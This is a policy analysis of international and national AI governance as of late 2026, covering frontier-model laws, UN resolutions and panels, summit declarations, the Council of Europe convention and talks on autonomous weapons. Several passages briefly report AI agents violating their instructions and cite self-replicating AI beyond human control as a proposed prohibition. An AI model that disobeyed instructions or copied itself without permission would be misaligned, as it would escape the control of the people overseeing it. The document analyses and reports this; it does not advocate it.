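The evidence suggests that shared authors and advisers explain the European code's similarities more than copying does. The AI Act required officials to take international approaches into account when they prepared the code, but this requirement was not specific to Seoul. CSIS attributes the similarities to a "coevolution" among the same companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the European group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote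 the California report.

Voluntary pledges can therefore become law through national legislation. Companies had tried out the frameworks before legislators required them, which is broadly consistent with the argument from learning. But people were already drafting laws, and the pledges seem to have affected what those laws contained more than whether they passed.

### Penalties and current status

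| Law | Status, early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

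For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The American fines are small enough for a large company to ignore, though it could lose customers if a public finding showed that it broke its own safety rules.

The European law also covers more models. Its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified about 15 models between the two thresholds and three above both. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so the true numbers are probably higher.

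In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products like medical devices would be later still. The proposal did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

SB 53 makes voluntary promises binding in an unusual way, by exposing developers to fines for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. A company that promises an outside audit before every release can therefore break the law by skipping one, but it promises almost nothing if it says only that it "may consider" an audit. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law could encourage companies to write less into their frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its voluntary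 policy, and the researchers assessed the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system is a clearer case of text moving from a non-binding document into law. The OECD adopted the first version in its 2019 recommendation on AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act instead defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques. Critics said the list would cover ordinary statistical software and quickly become outdated.

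In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act the following month, and the final law uses the same words. It also includes the OECD's points that AI systems vary in autonomy and may adapt after deployment. According to the Act's preamble, its definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. California's definition, which SB 53 uses, has nearly the same wording.

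The matching wording, the timing and the preamble make the influence hard to dispute. It probably ran both ways, because the OECD knew that European legislators were waiting for its revision. But a definition is easy to borrow because it settles which systems a law covers without requiring anyone to test or report anything. Governments and companies also gain from sharing one, since a business can then work out once whether its product counts as AI. A limit on releasing dangerous models would impose costs, so the definition's success is a poor guide to how such a limit would fare.

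### Other states, armies and repeal

National law creates no duty towards other countries, so the United States and China can each relax their rules when they fear falling behind, which is the problem a treaty is supposed to solve.

Governments also tend to exempt their own most sensitive uses of AI from their AI laws. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws regulate developers, not the armed forces. States therefore need some kind of agreement with each other, even an informal one, on human control of weapons.

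A later government can repeal national law too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The California and New York laws still use that threshold, but they are now under federal pressure too.

In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws he considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so his administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws.

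Two draft bills from 2026 would override state AI laws and replace some of them with federal rules. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that this would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would go further by giving developers a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

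Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing a federal standard, the companies' frameworks would again be largely voluntary in the United States, although the AI Act would still apply to models they offered in Europe.

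## What UN and summit declarations on AI have led to

Each operative paragraph of a General Assembly resolution begins with a verb that usually indicates the paragraph's effect. "Encourages", "invites" and "calls upon" introduce requests, which governments may ignore. "Establishes" and "decides" introduce decisions that take effect, but mainly inside the UN. Treaties normally use "shall" to impose a duty, but UN and summit texts on AI hardly ever use it to tell governments what to do.

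| Text | Support | Typical wording for governments |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | UNESCO's 193 members, by consensus | "should" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "resolve", "encourage" |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | "encourages", "calls upon" |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | "encourages", "calls upon" |
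| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | "we commit" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the US and the UK | "affirm", "underline" |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | General Assembly, without a vote | "encourages" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at publication | "recognise", "take note" |

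### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global text on the ethics of AI, which covers subjects from data protection to gender equality. One of its firmest passages says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and rewarding or penalising them accordingly). The United States took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

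UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires members to put each recommendation before the relevant national authorities and report on what they have done about it. A government can lawfully reject the entire Recommendation but is still legally required to report, although UNESCO has no way to penalise one that doesn't.

UNESCO also wrote a questionnaire that helps governments review their AI laws, institutions and skills. Chile was the first country to complete it. In May 2024 the Chilean government published a revised national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presents both as following its Recommendation. That is credible for the policy but less so for the bill, because the bill's risk categories closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act.

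There is little sign that UNESCO's passage on scoring and surveillance changed anything. The EU has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025, but the European Commission had proposed the ban seven months before UNESCO adopted the text. China joined the UNESCO consensus and still runs one of the world's largest camera surveillance networks.

### The 2024 resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

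The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, and 123 countries including China co-sponsored it, as the Morning Star reported. Most of it encourages governments to develop safeguards and to help poorer countries benefit from AI. Its strongest paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In 2021, the UN human rights office had recommended banning such systems. The resolution makes a request instead of imposing a ban, but it gives the idea the support of governments, which an expert report could not. It set up no body to check whether states had stopped using these systems.

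China drafted the second resolution, 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries, and the United States co-sponsored it in return. China and Zambia then formed the Group of Friends that spoke at the 2026 Dialogue. Members can use the Group to coordinate their positions and arrange training, but neither resolution obliges anyone to pay for the training.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia proposed an amendment on non-interference in domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. Most of the Compact's commitments have no measure of success, although governments use "we commit" in it more often than "we encourage". The promises governments kept were to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Both needed only a further decision by the Assembly, whereas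 promises about connecting schools or protecting children depend on what 193 governments do at home. Guterres has also proposed a voluntary fund for AI capacity, with a target of $3 billion.

### The scientific panel

Diplomats took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its strongest verb, "requires", applies to candidates for the Panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. The Assembly encourages governments to support the two bodies, for example by paying the travel costs of delegates from developing countries.

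The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, although the United States could have forced one. That same morning, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and was the only state to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States did ask for a recorded vote, on appointing the Panel's members. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to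 the Russian nominee, citing his links to a leading state-owned bank.

The Inquirer reports two further American objections. The United States said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence, although the Panel would gain no such authority. It also said the selection of the Panel's members had not been transparent. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but Guterres made the final choice, and the Assembly could only accept or reject his whole list.

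The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Two are Chinese and two are American, so American scientists help write the reports even though the US government voted against the appointments.

The Panel's task is to review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. It may also publish shorter briefs, and its co-chairs can discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel may not examine military AI or tell governments which policies to adopt. It has no right to inspect a model or demand documents from a developer, so if a company withholds evidence of a dangerous capability, the Panel can only point out that the evidence is missing.

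Governments do not have to approve the Panel's findings. In the UN's climate panel, government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. The AI scientists can therefore write more freely and quickly, but governments can say they never agreed to findings they dislike.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report five days before the Dialogue. It estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and said that such violations are accumulating. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to legislation, and concluded that evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin". The panel plans a brief on that subject.

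The report collects evidence that was mostly available elsewhere, so its main value is to governments without their own experts. It is too early to look for effects on policy. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### The Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations, with over 60 ministers. Even the lower count of delegations is about 84% of the UN's members, far more states than attended any of the AI summits.

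Resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to two days of discussion a year. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules or settle disputes, and it does not cover military AI. In 2026 its formal output was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations did not negotiate the summary, so no government has accepted it, even as a political commitment.

The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

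1. AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh its benefits against its risks.
2. Countries remain divided by their access to computing power, data and skills, and closing the gap will take sustained investment.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

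Probably no delegation would object to the first two. The third is more optimistic than the national statements, several of which did not mention human rights. None of the four requires a developer to test a model or a government to pass a law. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

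The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task because they must consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Those understandings would still be non-binding, but governments would have negotiated them, so a state could not later dismiss one as only the chairs' opinion. They will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, although the scientists' terms run until February 2029.

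In its earlier *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation argues that what happens between the two meetings will determine whether broad participation leads to a shared political understanding. It names child protection as a promising subject. That seems right, because governments that disagree about surveillance or export controls can agree that AI-generated images of child abuse should be illegal, and many already have laws against them.

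### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to support an international network of research on the risks. The clearest result is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition traces the report's mandate to the countries at Bletchley (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. Bengio leads the report and also co-chairs the UN Panel, which should help the two avoid contradicting each other but makes them less able to check each other independently.

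The summits have been worse at setting limits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risks, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. That summit ended in February 2025 without any agreed thresholds, and the French hosts gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vance's speech at the summit, which warned against excessive regulation, is the best guide to the American reasons. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A firmer text might have won British support,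 but it would have been further from the American position.

The Paris summit led to some new organisations. France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. Two months later, the International Energy Agency opened an observatory on AI's energy use. Neither the foundation nor the observatory has any power over developers.

In New Delhi a year later, the host government made development the central theme, and the United States and Britain rejoined the signatories. India listed 88 countries and international organisations, including China, as supporters when it published the declaration on 21 February 2026. The declaration describes its main initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, as voluntary and non-binding. The United States signed in the same week that Kratsios told the summit his government "totally"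 rejected global governance of AI. He saw no conflict between the two, and he was right about the text, because nothing in it required the United States to change its policy.

### The November 2026 vote

By the autumn of 2026, Russia had drafted its own resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It went to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release on the session. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is more reliable.

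The draft was mild. In it, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and would support the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant quotes a clause saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The United States voted against the draft, although the resolution it led in March 2024 had used almost identical words.

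Most of the recorded objections concerned how Russia had gone about it:

- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. This was probably the 2027 review of the Compact.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
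- Britain said that the vote itself showed there was no consensus.
- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

The EU's point is reasonable, because Resolution 79/325 gives the next Dialogue's co-chairs the job of finding common understandings, and a text Russia had put to a vote six months earlier could have limited what they could do. Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that want a digital future "without the diktat" of a few states and corporations.

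As a group, the 57 do not oppose UN work on AI. Only two states had voted against the Panel in February, and the EU, Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland had all welcomed it. Many of these governments have also been reluctant to give Russia diplomatic successes on any subject since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States, however, objects to the UN's role as well as to this draft.

The 79 states that voted yes were not united in favour of stricter rules either. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for a draft that Russia presented as serving developing countries. Zambia abstained because there was no secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. The funding was not secured because the 2025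 resolution had left travel support to voluntary donations.

The vote shows that the General Assembly no longer routinely adopts AI texts by consensus. Because only 79 of 193 member states supported this resolution, it would also contribute little to customary law.

The draft still needs the approval of the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December. No Assembly vote was publicly known by 5 December. Every UN member also sits on the Second Committee, so the final result is likely to be similar to the committee's.

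### The call for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to skip general principles and agree on a short list of prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on such a list by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Their examples of what to prohibit included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

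With less than a month left before the deadline, governments were not publicly known to have concluded such an agreement or opened formal negotiations on one, so they will very likely miss it. Fifteen months was a short time to negotiate a text that needed both wide support and enforcement, given that diplomats took eleven months to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot make recommendations.

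States have endorsed parts of the list. The Lima statement covers American and Chinese nuclear weapons, and UNESCO's members agreed that mass surveillance by AI is unacceptable. Neither agreement includes a means of enforcement.

Ressa and Bengio, who also signed the call, now lead the UN Panel together. Its mandate prevents them from recommending red lines in its reports. They can still publish evidence about which behaviours are most dangerous, and governments that want prohibitions could cite it.

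### Institutions, national policies and treaty duties

The declarations' clearest results are institutions. The Compact and resolution 79/325 led to the Panel and the Dialogue, and Bletchley led to the safety report. The causal link is easy to establish because each was set up after a text called for it. All of them produce information or discussion. Governments gave up little by creating them, since they kept control of their own AI policies.

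Effects on national policy are fewer and harder to prove. Chile's AI policy is one of the better examples. The Bletchley summit may also have contributed to the creation of AI safety institutes. The British and American governments both announced theirs around the time of the summit, although Britain's grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI set up months earlier. The summit gave both governments a deadline and an audience, and it probably encouraged Japan and others to follow. The wording of the declaration had little to do with these effects.

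No state is known to have accepted a treaty duty on AI as a result of any of these texts. The Council of Europe began drafting its convention in 2022, before all of them except UNESCO's Recommendation, and WAICO's firmest duties concern membership. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations by passing a resolution, as it did for the UN's 2024 convention on cybercrime. Russia also proposed that process, and won the 2019 vote by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, over opposition from the United States and the EU. Five years later the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. A narrow majority on a Russian draft can therefore lead to a treaty, but the 2019 resolution set up a committee to write one, and the UN's account of the November draft on AI mentions no such committee.

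## Two attempts at binding AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and autonomous weapons

Some governments have tried to write binding rules on AI instead of waiting for non-binding declarations to become binding. The Council of Europe finished a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but it has not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, began in 2014. On 21 November 2026, the talks again ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

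### How the Council of Europe wrote its convention

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), a body of national legislators, asked governments for a binding instrument on AI. It wanted the instrument to be open to non-European states, address everyone involved with AI, and include ways to ensure that parties carried it out. Governments opened the instrument to non-European states but met the other two requests only in part.

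A committee negotiated the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. Data Phoenix reports that the participants included all 46 Council members, the European Union, and 11 other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives from civil society, universities, industry and international organisations also participated. China took no part. The Council's ministers adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

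The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system. Most of its articles oblige each party to "adopt or maintain" measures for some purpose. The main ones are:

- protecting human rights, equality, privacy and democratic processes wherever AI could affect them;
- identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use "where appropriate";
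- documenting systems that could significantly affect human rights, and giving people enough information to contest a decision;
- letting those people complain to a competent authority.

Parties must also consider whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the convention does not ban any itself.

Suppose that Norway ratifies the convention and its welfare agency uses AI to help decide who receives a disability benefit. Norway would have to ensure that a rejected applicant could learn enough about the system to challenge the result, and that someone would hear her complaint. If Norwegian administrative law already guaranteed both, the government could "maintain" that law without changing it.

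The duties are much weaker for advanced AI. The convention sets no computing threshold, names no dangerous capability and specifies no test. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months developing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon before the convention applied to it.

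### Companies, national security and defence

Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

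The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures without describing them. A government that chose other measures could rely on a voluntary code, and the convention gives nobody the authority to rule the code inadequate.

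The convention excludes national defence altogether. A party may also choose not to apply it to AI that protects its national security interests, but on the understanding that it will still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's surveillance system could therefore be exempt from the convention's rules on documentation and complaints, although existing human rights treaties would still apply to it.

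### Follow-up and ratification

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, consider amendments and help to settle disputes amicably. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done to implement the convention. Each must also assign a domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference cannot fine or overrule a government. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that critics say the convention lacks enforcement mechanisms.

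People in Council of Europe member states can still take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, under the older European Convention on Human Rights, if its use of an AI system violates their rights. Americans and Canadians have no such option.

Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They are 15 Council members, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified the convention, completing the process on 15 May. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Magliveras's count of no ratifications in August therefore omitted the EU's.

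The convention needs five ratifications. The EU's counts as one, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members. On 23 October, the Dutch database still showed only the EU's ratification. The convention was therefore not in force in early December, because even if four others had ratified the next day, the three-month wait would have delayed it until at least February 2027.

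The EU also had to change less than any other signatory, because it had already adopted the AI Act. Ratification would make it harder for the EU to abandon those rules without breaking a promise to other states, but only once the convention is in force.

### Did Europe weaken the text to keep others on board?

The main criticism of the convention concerns its coverage of private companies. When the committee finished its draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that it "did not fully reach the AI systems that have the greatest impact", meaning those in the private sector. An early draft from January 2023 had covered both public and private developers. Press reports during the negotiations named the United States as the main government trying to limit the treaty to public bodies. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* finds that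 the setting in which states negotiated affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

There is good evidence that negotiators narrowed this part of the text, but the evidence is weaker for the exemptions, which SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes as necessary to satisfy many nations. European governments also wanted room for national security, as the exemption in their own AI Act shows. The defence exclusion follows from the Council's 1949 founding statute, which keeps national defence out of its work, rather than from American pressure.

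Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, called the result "a strong and balanced text" with "a potentially global reach", Irish Tech News reports. Her case has merit, because a treaty that strictly regulated companies might have attracted only European states, most of which would soon be under the AI Act anyway. Letting parties choose how to regulate companies also allows the EU and Norway to accept strict duties while others accept looser ones. Even CAIDP supported much of the text, as it wrote in *Council of Europe Publishes Explanatory Memo for AI Treaty*.

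Europe made the concession to gain wider participation, but so far none of the five non-European signatories has ratified. The United States signed under Biden, and the Trump administration is very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve an international AI treaty. Canada or Japan could still ratify, which would give the concession some value even without the United States.

### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2025

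Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, which mostly restate existing law. They affirm, for example, that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They do not specify how much control a commander must have over a drone that picks its own targets.

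Many governments wanted to go further at the treaty's Review Conference in December 2021, but Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). In October 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on governments to start negotiating a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026".

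The parties responded a month later by asking the experts to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this would take up all the time until the 2026 deadline without anyone negotiating a treaty.

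Supporters also took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection.

| Vote | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | A report from the Secretary-General |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Further exchanges between states |

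The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. Russia voted against all three. The majorities in favor show that most governments want the discussion to continue, but none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and said it did not reflect most states' wish to begin negotiating.

### The draft elements of September 2026

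The experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair revised as delegations commented. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group had provisionally agreed on this wording, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until the whole text was final.

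In the first week of September 2026, the group reached consensus on a set of elements. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the text defines autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that it does not deal with weapons designed to attack people directly, and said that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it. According to the UN transcript, Turkey said it would join the consensus on a "clear understanding" of what the elements meant. Such statements let governments accept the same text while still disagreeing about what it means.

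The elements could still help negotiators, because a treaty on autonomous weapons must first settle which weapons it covers, and governments had argued about that for a decade. The ICRC also wanted to move quickly. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argued that users of these weapons probably will not know exactly who or what they will strike, or when and where.

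### How one objection changed the mandate

The next Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had called for it to open formal negotiations, and an Irish-led group had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

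The parties take decisions by consensus. Nobody needs to vote yes, but a text fails if even one party formally objects. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days:

1. Supporters proposed that states "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegations had bracketed the main parts as disputed and suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
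3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
4. Overnight, this became a protocol again, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions" and a presumption that it would be a protocol. The presumption then disappeared.
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft asked states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would bind them.
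6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks took place behind closed doors, so this sequence of events depends heavily on one side's account, though other reports confirm the result. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will again decide by consensus.

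The majority kept making concessions because it had more to lose. The expert group's mandate was ending, so failing to agree would have left treaty supporters with no process at all, which would have suited a government that wanted no new rules. Such a government can keep objecting until the text is weak enough, and it can cite procedure instead of defending its policy. Russia had already held up the agenda on Monday, and delegates said its negotiators had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes earlier disputes over the rules of procedure and the presence of observers, and was not surprised that few delegations seemed willing to chair the conference.

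Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It appears to object mainly to a legal duty rather than to human control itself, because just a day earlier Bessent had described the understanding from Shenzhen on keeping humans in military decisions.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). It is a real but small step beyond the 2023 mandate, since the experts may now write an instrument instead of elements for one. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his deadline as one for starting negotiations, and governments missed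 it in either case.

### Moving to another forum

Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons must now negotiate elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s, or ask the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee. Russia and the United States could refuse to take part, but neither could stop the others from adopting a text. After the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, suggested following the example of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

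A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. If Ireland, Brazil and New Zealand banned weapons that target people without human approval, Russia could keep using them in Ukraine. The ban might still make such weapons harder to sell or to defend in public, and members could refuse to host them for allies outside the treaty. Supporters have to decide whether they would gain more from those effects than from another two years of talks with the countries that have the weapons.

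Some governments may want to draft a treaty outside the convention while the experts continue in Geneva, which would give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise. By 5 December, no group of states was publicly known to have started negotiating one.

### Comparing the two

| | Council of Europe convention | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 members, 11 other states and the EU | 128 parties |
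| Decision rule | Negotiators sought consensus, but members could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| United States | Signed in 2024; has not ratified | Opposes binding rules for now |
| China | Took no part | Takes part; has backed a ban on use, but with a very narrow definition |
| Precision | Low; broad duties with many qualifications | Agreed elements, including a description of the weapons, but no agreed binding prohibitions |
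| Enforcement | Domestic oversight and reports to other parties; no international penalty | None agreed |
| Status, early December 2026 | Finished; not in force | Drafting until 2028; legal form undecided |

China's position is less helpful to supporters of a treaty than it sounds. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that an army would have little reason to buy, because, among other criteria, they had to be impossible to switch off once started.

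The consensus rule helps explain the weaker result in Geneva, since a majority vote on 20 November would almost certainly have produced a negotiating mandate. But a powerful state can also influence a text without a veto if negotiators want its signature. The United States had no vote when the Council's ministers adopted their convention, yet negotiators gave it much of what it wanted on companies because they hoped it would join.

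Neither case provides good evidence on whether states could agree on binding safety rules for the most capable models. The convention is mainly about rights, and its drafters did not try to limit model development. Autonomous weapons are unusually hard to restrict by treaty because armies already use some and want better ones. Governments might find it easier to ban something none of them wants, such as an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control.

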